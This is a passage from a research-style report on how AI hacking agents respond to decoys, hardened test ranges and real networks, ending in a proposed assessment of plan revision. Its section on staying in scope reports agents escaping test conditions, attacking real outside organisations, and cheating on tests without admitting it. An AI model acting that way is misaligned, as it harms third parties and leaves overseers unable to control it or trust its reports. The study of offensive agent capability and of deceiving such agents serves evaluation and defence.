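The researchers ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three defences.

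| Defence | Runs in which the agent took data | Commands spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Layered decoys | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoys, plus a defender that restores any machine that touches one | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The fall from two successes to none is too small to establish that decoys stopped the agent. If decoys made no difference and the two successes fell at random among the 20 runs, both would land in the ten runs without decoys about 24% of the time. Pooling the runs from all three defences lowers that chance to about 6%, but an agent that fails in eight of ten undefended runs has little room to do worse. Singer and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative.

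The share of commands sent to decoys is more striking, but it depends on how many of the machines were decoys. If most were, an agent that picked machines at random would also send most of its commands to decoys.

Scripted attackers did much better than the agent in the same paper. On the Equifax network, two of them achieved all their goals without decoys, and 86% and 99% of them against layered decoys. The scripts were fast enough to explore every route, including the false ones. The agent's ability to reconsider apparently gave it no advantage, but it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

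### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

In 2026, Kerri Prinos, Lilianne Brush and Cameron Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave 21 models a questionnaire that an earlier study had given to 47 people. Each of its 174 questions showed a snapshot of a system, such as a file listing or a web server's log. The models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps.

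*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% compared with 44%. Both differences could be partly due to models marking more lines, but the summary doesn't give how often they marked harmless ones.

In the best-known result, models that expressed suspicion of a trap in their reasoning still marked it for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in 10% and attacked 68%.

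Prinos and colleagues call this a recognition–action gap. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between recognising traps and resisting them was only 0.08. This suggests that models that name more traps don't attack fewer of them, although 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Because the correlation compares models with one another, it doesn't show whether naming a particular trap makes a model less likely to attack it. It therefore doesn't establish the summary's claim that recognising a trap is essentially no guide to whether a model will resist it.

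The quotations in the summary also show different kinds of behaviour. Opus 4.8 attacked a trap it hadn't recognised, after deciding that nothing looked like bait. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two decoy lines, then attacked a trap on a different line. Claude Opus 4.7 did attack the item it suspected, but considered it only a possible decoy. In the clearest case, a model described a file called passwords.txt as an obvious honeypot and then marked it for attack. If the 73.4% includes answers like Kimi's, in which a model suspected one item and attacked another, it overstates the gap.

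Choosing a decoy in the questionnaire also triggered no alarm. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) explains that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, so its marks are judgements about what to attack, made without carrying out any attack. A model that lost its access after touching a decoy might choose more carefully.

The same limitation affects the study's finding about decoys. They made people 22% less likely to target the real weaknesses but had no significant effect on models, and the summary advises defenders not to count on decoys to distract an AI attacker. A model answering a questionnaire can mark both the decoy and the real weakness, whereas in Perry's live runs, each command the agent ran on a decoy was one it couldn't run on a real machine.

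### What the gap means for reading transcripts

An agent has revised its plan only if its later actions differ from what it would otherwise have done, for example by checking a suspicious item against something else, leaving it alone or no longer relying on what it found there. An assessor shouldn't count a remark in the transcript such as "this looks like a honeypot" as a revision by itself.

If an agent remarks that an item may be planted but uses it anyway, it may have decided that the risk was worth taking, or the remark may have had no influence on its choice. The transcript will often look the same in both cases. An assessor could learn more by penalizing the agent for setting off alarms and telling it about the penalty beforehand. If the agent was weighing the risk, it should become more cautious about the items it suspects most.

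An agent may ignore a decoy because it suspects a trap, because it didn't notice the decoy, or because it has already found something better. Only the first reason is evidence of good judgement, and it can't be identified from a single run unless the agent writes down its suspicions.

### Decoys built during the attack

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six common kinds of fixed decoy against six models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps over a 20-step stretch. The researchers think that advanced agents notice inconsistencies in fixed decoys and return to the real target. That may be right, but an agent that never engaged with the decoys would score just as low.

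Their alternative is a decoy system that grows as the agent explores it. When the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has done so far. A separate program checks that the new file is consistent with everything the agent has seen, then saves it. To train the small model, the researchers generated several possible decoys at each step, simulated an attacker's response to each and kept the one that best kept the attacker engaged.

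In tests of a decoy system, four models attacked 15 web applications, for a total of 60 scenarios. The decoy received 49.9% of the agents' tool calls, and after an agent first entered it, 57.2% of that agent's actions stayed there. Of the agents' reports that they had completed the task, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy. No agent exploited a real target in any scenario, even with three attempts at each.

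The real applications remained reachable throughout, so an agent could have left the decoy and returned to them at any time. The false reports suggest that many agents saw no reason to leave, and it is not clear that they had one. A careful agent may find contradictions in a fixed decoy, but AgentSnare tries to prevent them from arising. A test of plan revision can't fairly penalize an agent for believing evidence that passes every check available to it, so the test needs decoys with flaws that the agent could detect.

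### Fake secrets in the final report

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys mainly to identify attackers. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and credentials. During the attack, once a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a predicted weak spot, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

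Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 targets without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX is an attack framework released in July 2026 that criminals and spies were using by late August. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke into 20 of the same 40 targets and 15 of 20 in a second set without the defence, but none in either set with it. The AgentSnare applications come from the same collection of 40, so weak attackers probably don't fully explain the lack of break-ins there.

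These drops don't show that the agents believed the decoys, because the router moved the agents whether or not they believed them. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack still worked, but only on the copy.

ARTEX's written reports are better evidence. Roh and colleagues checked them for planted secrets in two versions of the defence, covering 120 tasks and 110 valid runs.

| What happened with the planted secret | Runs |
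|---|---|
| The researchers' program extracted none | 55 |
| It appeared in a tool's output, but ARTEX never recorded it | 18 |
| ARTEX recorded it and questioned it | 7 |
| ARTEX reported it as genuine | 30 |

ARTEX recorded a planted secret in 37 runs and accepted it as genuine in 30 of them. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had no working attack, so the false finding came entirely from a decoy.

ARTEX's doubts came from consistency checks. For example, it distrusted one page because the page always returned the same secret and appeared to succeed even when it should have failed. In another run, it called an administrator's password a decoy because the login failed, then reported that a planted key from the same file was genuine. The failed login was a good reason to suspect the whole file.

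Ten reports called at least one item a decoy, but five of these still presented a planted value as genuine. The researchers didn't reconstruct the order in which ARTEX found the items, so it may have accepted some of the values before it had reason to be suspicious. Even so, it could have corrected them in the final report.

Opus 4.8, the stronger model, never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. This is encouraging, but it is hard to compare with ARTEX's result because the two agents were tested differently. Opus 4.8 chose one value to submit, while a program extracted ARTEX's value from its findings, report or command output. Both agents were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but only Opus 4.8's instructions listed examples and asked it to note any decoys. The study also kept only one run per task for each defence, and it classified the reports in a single pass with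 help from a language model.

### When a real weakness is also within reach

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether agents take decoys when they could use a genuine weakness. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a working key. Decoys elsewhere on the service included a backup file with a fake key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters found the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

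The model did this in two sessions with slightly different decoys, but the sessions had the same random seed and used the same number of tokens, so the second adds almost no evidence. The model gave no sign of recognising the decoys. It found what it needed first, so it had no reason to look further.

*AgentTrap* also places decoys beside a real weakness. According to Roh and colleagues, it reduced attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

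In his main study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the agent was bound to look. He used a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, told it which pages to try, and ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the agent lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a planted key | 0 | 19 |

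Ghifiardi concludes that ordinary hardening (closing the leak) accounted for all the prevention and that the decoy added detection. The detection result is clear, but the comparison could not have shown any extra prevention from the decoy, because closing the leak had already reduced attack success to zero. A decoy might still help prevent attacks on a system with a second, undiscovered weakness.

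Larger tests also support using decoys as alarms. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, reports that in 95.9% of 951 attacks by ten models, decoys warned the defender before the attack succeeded. The median warning came eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action.

Agents' behavior after they fall for a decoy is a more direct test of plan revision. In a smaller experiment with several agents working at once, three of Ghifiardi's agents used the planted key and lost their access within a minute of receiving it. The service refused their next 58 requests, including some made minutes later with the same key. The refusals were good evidence against the key, but at least some of the agents didn't act on it.

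In another run, an agent with a legitimate task had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the planted key, used that instead and lost its access. The small models in *MemToC* similarly dropped correct answers in favour of wrong tool results. Ghifiardi's models were also small, so stronger agents may not behave this way.

### What happens when the attacker expects deception?

A warning that a system may contain decoys makes human attackers less effective. The Tularosa study included 130 professional red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them. Some faced decoys and some didn't, and some in each group were warned that there might be deception. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), those who were warned made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

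The warning presumably made the attackers doubt real findings too. An attacker who thinks any password might be a trap has to check the genuine ones as carefully as the planted ones, and may abandon some that would have worked.

Knowing about deception can make agents much better at spotting decoys, but it doesn't necessarily make them better attackers. Cordeiro and colleagues report that agents with this knowledge identified 97% of decoys, compared with 19% for agents without it. hrbrmstr describes Tracebit's repeat of the Tularosa study with AI agents, in which just mentioning that decoys might be present sharply reduced the agents' success. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models with a big drop.

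That result seems to conflict with the questionnaire, in which models attacked traps even after identifying them. Prinos and colleagues say the difference needs further study. One possible explanation is that a live agent has to choose how to spend its time, so suspicion can change what it does next, while a model answering a questionnaire loses nothing by marking a suspicious line.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows that planted evidence can make agents suspicious of real targets. The company tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a cloud environment with real weaknesses. In one condition, it planted a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Across four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), the number of runs that reached at least one objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents accepted the report and stopped early,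 without attacking targets they could have exploited.

Tracebit also combined the report with eight other kinds of deception. GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM, while the other four models never did. However, Astra's average run took 81 minutes instead of 9. Tracebit, which sells deception products, says it has found more capable models harder to deceive, but ten runs per model are too few to rank them reliably.

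The agents that believed the fake report avoided the supposed decoys, as a cautious attacker should. Their mistake was trusting one planted document instead of checking the targets themselves. They would get full marks on a test that only rewards avoiding decoys, so such a test also needs genuine targets that look suspicious.

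## Do newer models adapt on large test networks and real systems?

Most of the agents that repeated failed steps or abandoned good ones ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models get much further on large networks. This may be partly because agents have become better at changing their plans, but it could also be because newer models can use more techniques or because testers gave them more time and tokens.

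### Two ranges with a planned route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several generations of models on the same two ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker starts with access to the network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs physical equipment.

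*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on the first range, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. On the second range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps on the first range with 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

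| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | None |

The rise from three to six finished runs could be luck. If the nine successes were spread at random over the 20 runs, the newer checkpoint would get six or more about 18% of the time. Its three successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

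Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total, so the other seven averaged only about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. Perhaps the range has a few hard steps around step 18, and a model that gets past them usually reaches the end. Newer models evidently get past them, since The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range.

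AISI estimated in the original paper that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, but gave 20 hours in its later posts. The same performance counts as over 40% more expert work under the later estimate, so any claim about how many hours of expert work a model can do on this range is rough.

Both ranges are easier targets than a well-defended network. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms. It concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI's ranges still lacked these defences when it tested open-weight models in July 2026.

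The lack of penalties is a serious limitation for studying plan revision. A wrong guess only uses up tokens, so an agent can do well by trying everything it can think of. The designers also placed the flaws along a planned route, so an agent that assumes there is always a way in, as CTF players do, will be right.

### What do extra tokens buy?

On AISI's ranges, each tenfold increase in the token budget advanced the agents by roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Opus 4.6's rise from 9.8 steps to about 16 is close to that maximum.

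This is a change from older models. AISI says that many of them plateaued quickly because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead, so a bigger token budget mostly raised costs rather than improving results. More tokens don't help an agent that keeps repeating the same failing command, and the newer models are clearly doing something better.

They may not be doing much better, though. On a hypothetical range, the first ten steps might take an average of 1 million tokens each in trial and error, and the later ones 15 million each. An agent that guessed until something worked, and learned nothing from its failures, would complete about 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, which almost exactly matches Opus 4.6's results. Real agents presumably learn something from their failures, but we can't tell from the curve how much of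 the gain comes from learning and how much from extra guesses.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges a similar problem. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says the record of steps completed against tokens used doesn't show whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan.

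Token efficiency is a little more informative. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, newer models can solve harder tasks, solve tasks more often, and solve the same task with fewer tokens. An agent that needs fewer tokens wastes fewer attempts, perhaps because it drops bad ideas sooner or because its first ideas are better.

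The same article reports that no tested model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would therefore have recorded only failures, even for models that can finish the range.

### A hardened range with no planned route

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separately managed Windows environments, for the company's offices, its network management and its research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and attack-detection software on the machines. The models started without a network login and had to gain administrative control of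 the research environment.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

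This is the strongest evidence so far that newer models can work out an attack rather than remember one. The designers didn't know the route existed, so nobody could have published a write-up of it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so the models couldn't look anything up either. They must have relied partly on techniques they already knew, but they had to discover which ones applied and how to combine them.

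Consistent with this, AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. Planning research recommends running experiments when the result could change the next action. AISI's description doesn't show how often the models started with a wrong hypothesis or how long they took to drop it.

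A separate test, CyScenarioBench, supports the same conclusion. Built by the AI security company Irregular, it measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including adapting and recovering from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In another Irregular test, which uses real, current software with no planted flaw, success on the easiest challenges rose from 14% to 63%. Success on both tests also depends on technical knowledge, so neither result measures adaptation alone.

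The Zero Energy runs don't show whether the newer models could have got in from outside the network. A configuration error in the range's router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside, so they could skip the outer machines that AISI had meant them to break into first. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed, so the error can't fully explain the newer models' success.

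All 23 successful runs were also on one small network. They show that the two models can solve that network very reliably, but not how often they would succeed on others. The network may have one weak point that a strong model can always find, which could explain all 23 successes.

The network's defences were incomplete too. AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The attack-detection software was automatic, and no human or AI responded to what the models did. In the experiments with AI defenders, by contrast, a defender could change a password or cut a connection during the attack. Zero Energy therefore tests whether a model can find its own route, but not whether it can recover after a defender closes that route.

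The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is similarly cautious. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

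### Agents and professionals on a university network

Simulated networks leave out much of what makes real ones confusing, such as forgotten machines, unusual devices and actual users. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals attacked the same network for up to 10 hours each.

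The researchers built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model creates specialist agents as it needs them and another component checks their findings. ARTEMIS also keeps notes and divides its work into sessions, so it can run much longer than most scaffolds. The researchers tested one version with only GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Entrants scored points for the severity and technical complexity of the flaws they found.

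| Entrant | Rank (of 15) | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour. The abstract compares ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only five of the ten.

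On a real network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as many points with the ARTEMIS scaffold as with CyAgent. The two scaffolds were almost level on Cybench's CTF challenges, at 48.6% and 45.9%, so the CTF results alone gave no reason to expect such a large difference.

Some of the other agents failed because they gave up or couldn't depart from a plan. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding flaws throughout their time. A scaffold called Incalmo found nothing at all. Lin and colleagues say it stalled during early reconnaissance because its task graph, the structure that tells it which task may follow which, was too rigid. (Two more agents refused the task.)

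Across ARTEMIS's two versions, 7 of the 22 flaws it reported weren't real, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, it tried a system's factory passwords and reported that they worked because the server's reply included a code that normally means success. The server had sent it back to the login page. Nobody had planted this evidence to mislead ARTEMIS, but it didn't check whether the reply showed the result it expected.

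The clearest failure to adapt involved a device for controlling other computers remotely. Eight of the ten professionals found that the device gave them control of Windows machines. ARTEMIS looked up published flaws in that version of the device's software, reported two minor misconfigurations and moved on. It seems to have relied on published information instead of examining the device itself. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces, which made the device harder to examine.

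To find out why ARTEMIS missed flaws like this one, Lin and colleagues asked the GPT-5 version to look for four flaws that people had found, with five levels of hints for each. It succeeded in 7 of 12 runs with the three more detailed levels, but in only 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. They conclude that ARTEMIS's main problem is recognising flaws rather than exploiting them. This is plausible, since it found each of the four at least once. But they tried each combination of flaw and hint level only once, and ARTEMIS failed to find the flaw in the remote-control device even with the most detailed hints.

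An old server had a web page that would not load in modern browsers, and the professionals all gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. This was a useful response to an unexpected obstacle, although the obstacle was smaller for an agent that already works from the command line.

The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the study can't show what ARTEMIS would do after a defender stopped it. The test was also limited to 10 hours, while most professional tests last a week or two. The researchers say their sample is too small for statistical tests, so a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. The false findings may also no longer be typical, because all the models date from 2025.

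### An attack on AISI's own cloud platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data or users. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' work.

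The models found real flaws, including one that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

Since the flaw was in AISI's private configuration and the staff didn't know about it, the model can't have learned the route from a write-up. The result is similar to the Zero Energy one, except that this system was built for real use, not for testing attackers. This is only one example, though, and AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed.

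The results also depended on whether the models could test their ideas. When they only read the platform's source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Some were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code that the models hadn't checked. Agents that probed the running system, or worked with a human who did, produced more reliable results. Real systems often differ from what a single file suggests, and models that can't test them have fewer ways to discover this.

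Even so, testing ideas on a live system leaves traces. A basic commercial alerting system raised no alerts, but a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to obtain other accounts' access and some unexpected network traffic. A security team that acted on those alerts might have interrupted the attack.

### Adapting well and staying in scope

Agents can also adapt in ways their operators did not want. UKTN reports in *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) that by early August 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test conditions, reached the internet and broken into outside organisations. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI attributes this partly to persistent pursuit of the goal and partly to tasks that were very hard or wrongly configured.

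These incidents are evidence that agents can change their plans outside the environment their testers prepared. They don't measure how well agents do this, because people notice and report the unusual cases. They also show that adapting well and staying within the assigned scope are separate properties. An agent that finds a new route after its first one fails has adapted, even if it wasn't permitted to use the new one. An agent that stops because it sees only forbidden routes has also responded correctly to the evidence, but it scores zero on a test that counts only break-ins.

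AISI has measured how often models leave the scope of its cyber tests, which it calls cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. For example, Mythos Preview got further than GPT-5.4 on The Last Ones but cheated about half as often.

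The two properties may still be related in some settings. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations that AISI published in September 2026. A more capable model may notice forbidden routes that a weaker one would miss, even if it is no more willing to use them.

Cheating also makes success harder to interpret, because a model may complete a difficult task by exploiting the test instead of the target, and the two can be hard to tell apart. On Zero Energy, the models exploited a mistake in the range's own router, an opening the designers hadn't intended. AISI still counted those runs as successes, which seems fair because the router was part of the network the models had permission to attack. Assessors can't rely on models to report cheating, since AISI found that they often didn't mention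 it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked.

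## How can an assessment measure plan revision?

In the design proposed below, the assessor closes a route the agent probably remembers, leaves another open, and records what the agent does next. Published studies have used several parts of this design separately.

### Three versions of each target

The assessor starts with a target that has a public write-up, such as the office whose records an attacker copied in three steps. The assessor then adds another route to the records, perhaps through a different machine, and builds three versions of the target.

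| Version | Published route | Alternative route | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Open | Open | Reach the records |
| Altered | Closed | Open | Reach the records by the alternative route |
| Unsolvable control | Closed | Closed | Stop and say so |

The published version includes the alternative route so that each version differs from the next in only one way. If only the altered version had the extra machine, an agent might score lower on it just because the larger network was confusing.

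Any of the five kinds of deviation can block the published route. An assessment should use several, because an agent may adapt well to a patched service but poorly to a missing password. Each version also needs its own flag, so that assessors can detect when an agent submits the one from the write-up.

The assessor then runs two scripted solutions, one for each route, against all three versions. The published solution should work only on the published version, and the alternative should work on every version except the control. Honarvar and colleagues similarly checked every challenge they altered.

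The control is harder to verify because a failed script shows only that one known route is closed. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent had to crash programs by exploiting known flaws, and some of its inputs also crashed the repaired versions. Either the repair was incomplete or the agent had found a different flaw.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, 2026) made ordinary tool-use tasks impossible by removing every tool that all the successful runs had used. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and found that about 94% were impossible. The error rate could easily be higher for attack targets, which offer many more possible routes than a fixed list of tools. Skilled testers and a strong agent should therefore attack each control target before the assessment. If an agent later breaks into one, the assessor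 should relabel it.

An agent may fail on the altered version because it sticks to the write-up, or because it can't carry out the alternative. The assessor can separate these causes by telling the agent, in a random half of the runs, that the published route is closed. If the success rate is 50% without this hint and 75% with it, failure to notice the change was a large part of the problem. If the rate is 50% in both groups, the alternative route was probably too hard.

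### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | Who can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in success | Success rate on published versions − success rate on altered versions | Program |
| Success after solving the original | Targets solved in both versions ÷ targets solved in the published version | Program |
| Delay | Steps from the first contrary observation to the first action on a new hypothesis | Human or model judge |
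| Repetition | Repeated actions ÷ all actions after the first contrary observation | Program for exact repeats, judge for close variations |
| False claims of success | Runs with a false claim ÷ all runs | Program, if agents report in a fixed form |
| Correct stopping | Control runs that end with the right conclusion for the right reason ÷ all control runs | Program for the stop, judge for the reason |
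| Actions out of scope | Runs with at least one forbidden action ÷ all runs | Program for network logs, judge for unclear cases |

When an assessment tests an agent on altered versions of targets it has already solved, it needs a baseline, because the agent might not solve the same target every time even without changes. Suppose an agent solves each target in half of its attempts, and the alteration makes no difference. Of the targets it solved once in the published version, it will solve only about half in the altered version, which looks like a failure to adapt. The assessor should run the published version of those targets again and compare the agent's success rate on that second run with its success rate on the altered version.

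To measure delay, the assessor has to decide when the evidence turned against the plan. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the point when decisive evidence first becomes available. At the office, this might be when the agent opens the settings file and finds no password. A failed attempt to exploit the known flaw is weaker evidence, and the agent in the earlier example was right to retry once, so the best possible delay is not always zero.

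An action counts as a new hypothesis only if it doesn't depend on the assumption that failed. Some runs will never include such an action, and averaging only the runs that do would leave out the worst failures to revise the plan. The report should give the share of runs that never change course, and treat their delays as longer than any observed delay when calculating the median.

### Scoring a correct stop

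Cheng and colleagues measure the opposite of correct stopping, which they call the false continue rate:

False continue rate = impossible tasks on which the agent continues ÷ all impossible tasks

The rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a small Qwen model. But the agents had to decide before starting whether their tools were sufficient, while an attacking agent usually has to try a route to find out that it is closed.

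The experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to an attack because some obstacles appeared only during the work. For example, one task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks, but it also avoided inventing a result, stopped in the required way and gave the correct reason in only 26. An assessor who scored only recognition would have reported 84% instead of 41%.

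In the same study, an automatic search found a scaffold that stopped correctly more often on impossible customer-service tasks. On new tasks, correct stopping stayed at 25%, while success on solvable tasks fell from 59% to 28%. These figures are rough because they come from one run on each of 32 tasks, but they show the danger of rewarding an agent for giving up. An assessor who measures correct stopping should always report how often the agent wrongly stops on solvable targets as well.

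The scaffold may also stop on the agent's behalf. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues had the scaffold declare tasks impossible, and it filed valid reports on 53 of the 64 tasks without the model writing any of them. Those stops are not evidence about the model's judgement, but they may matter to someone deciding whether to use the whole system.

A handful of controls is too few to show that an agent's error rate is low. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) tested an agent that compares software before and after an update to identify the flaw the update fixed. On five control updates that fixed no known security flaw, the agent correctly answered "unknown" every time. An agent that got 30% of such controls wrong would still get all five right about 17% of the time.

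### How far can judges be trusted?

Milner and colleagues' audit of CTF flags used two models as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Security researchers reviewed 92 of the runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that the transcript showed no attack.

Searching for suspicious keywords in the command that produced a flag did not distinguish unsupported flags from those backed by an attack. The search marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the others. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so a judge has to read the steps in order.

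Al-Kaswan and colleagues used one model to summarise each transcript and another to decide which milestones the agent had reached. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, every judge's kappa was below zero.

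Summaries are especially risky for measuring plan revision because they can omit the repetition an assessor wants to count. For example, nine failed logins might be summarized as "the agent tried to log in".

Neither study asked its judges to find the point at which an agent adopted a new hypothesis, so their agreement rates may not apply to that task. Two people should mark that point independently in a sample of transcripts, and the assessor should compare the model judge's marks with theirs. Marking by hand is slow. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' raters initially needed several hours per transcript and, with practice, somewhat less than an hour. At an hour per transcript, two people marking the same 100 transcripts would need 200 hours in total.

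The judges should first see the actions and results without the agent's commentary, so that they don't mistake a remark for a revision.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A drop in performance on altered targets doesn't by itself show that an agent relied on write-ups, because the alternative route may be harder. To estimate how much harder, the assessor can build a second set of targets that nobody has published. Each of these has an obvious main route instead of a published one and comes in the same three versions.

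Suppose the results are as follows.

| Targets | Main route open | Main route closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
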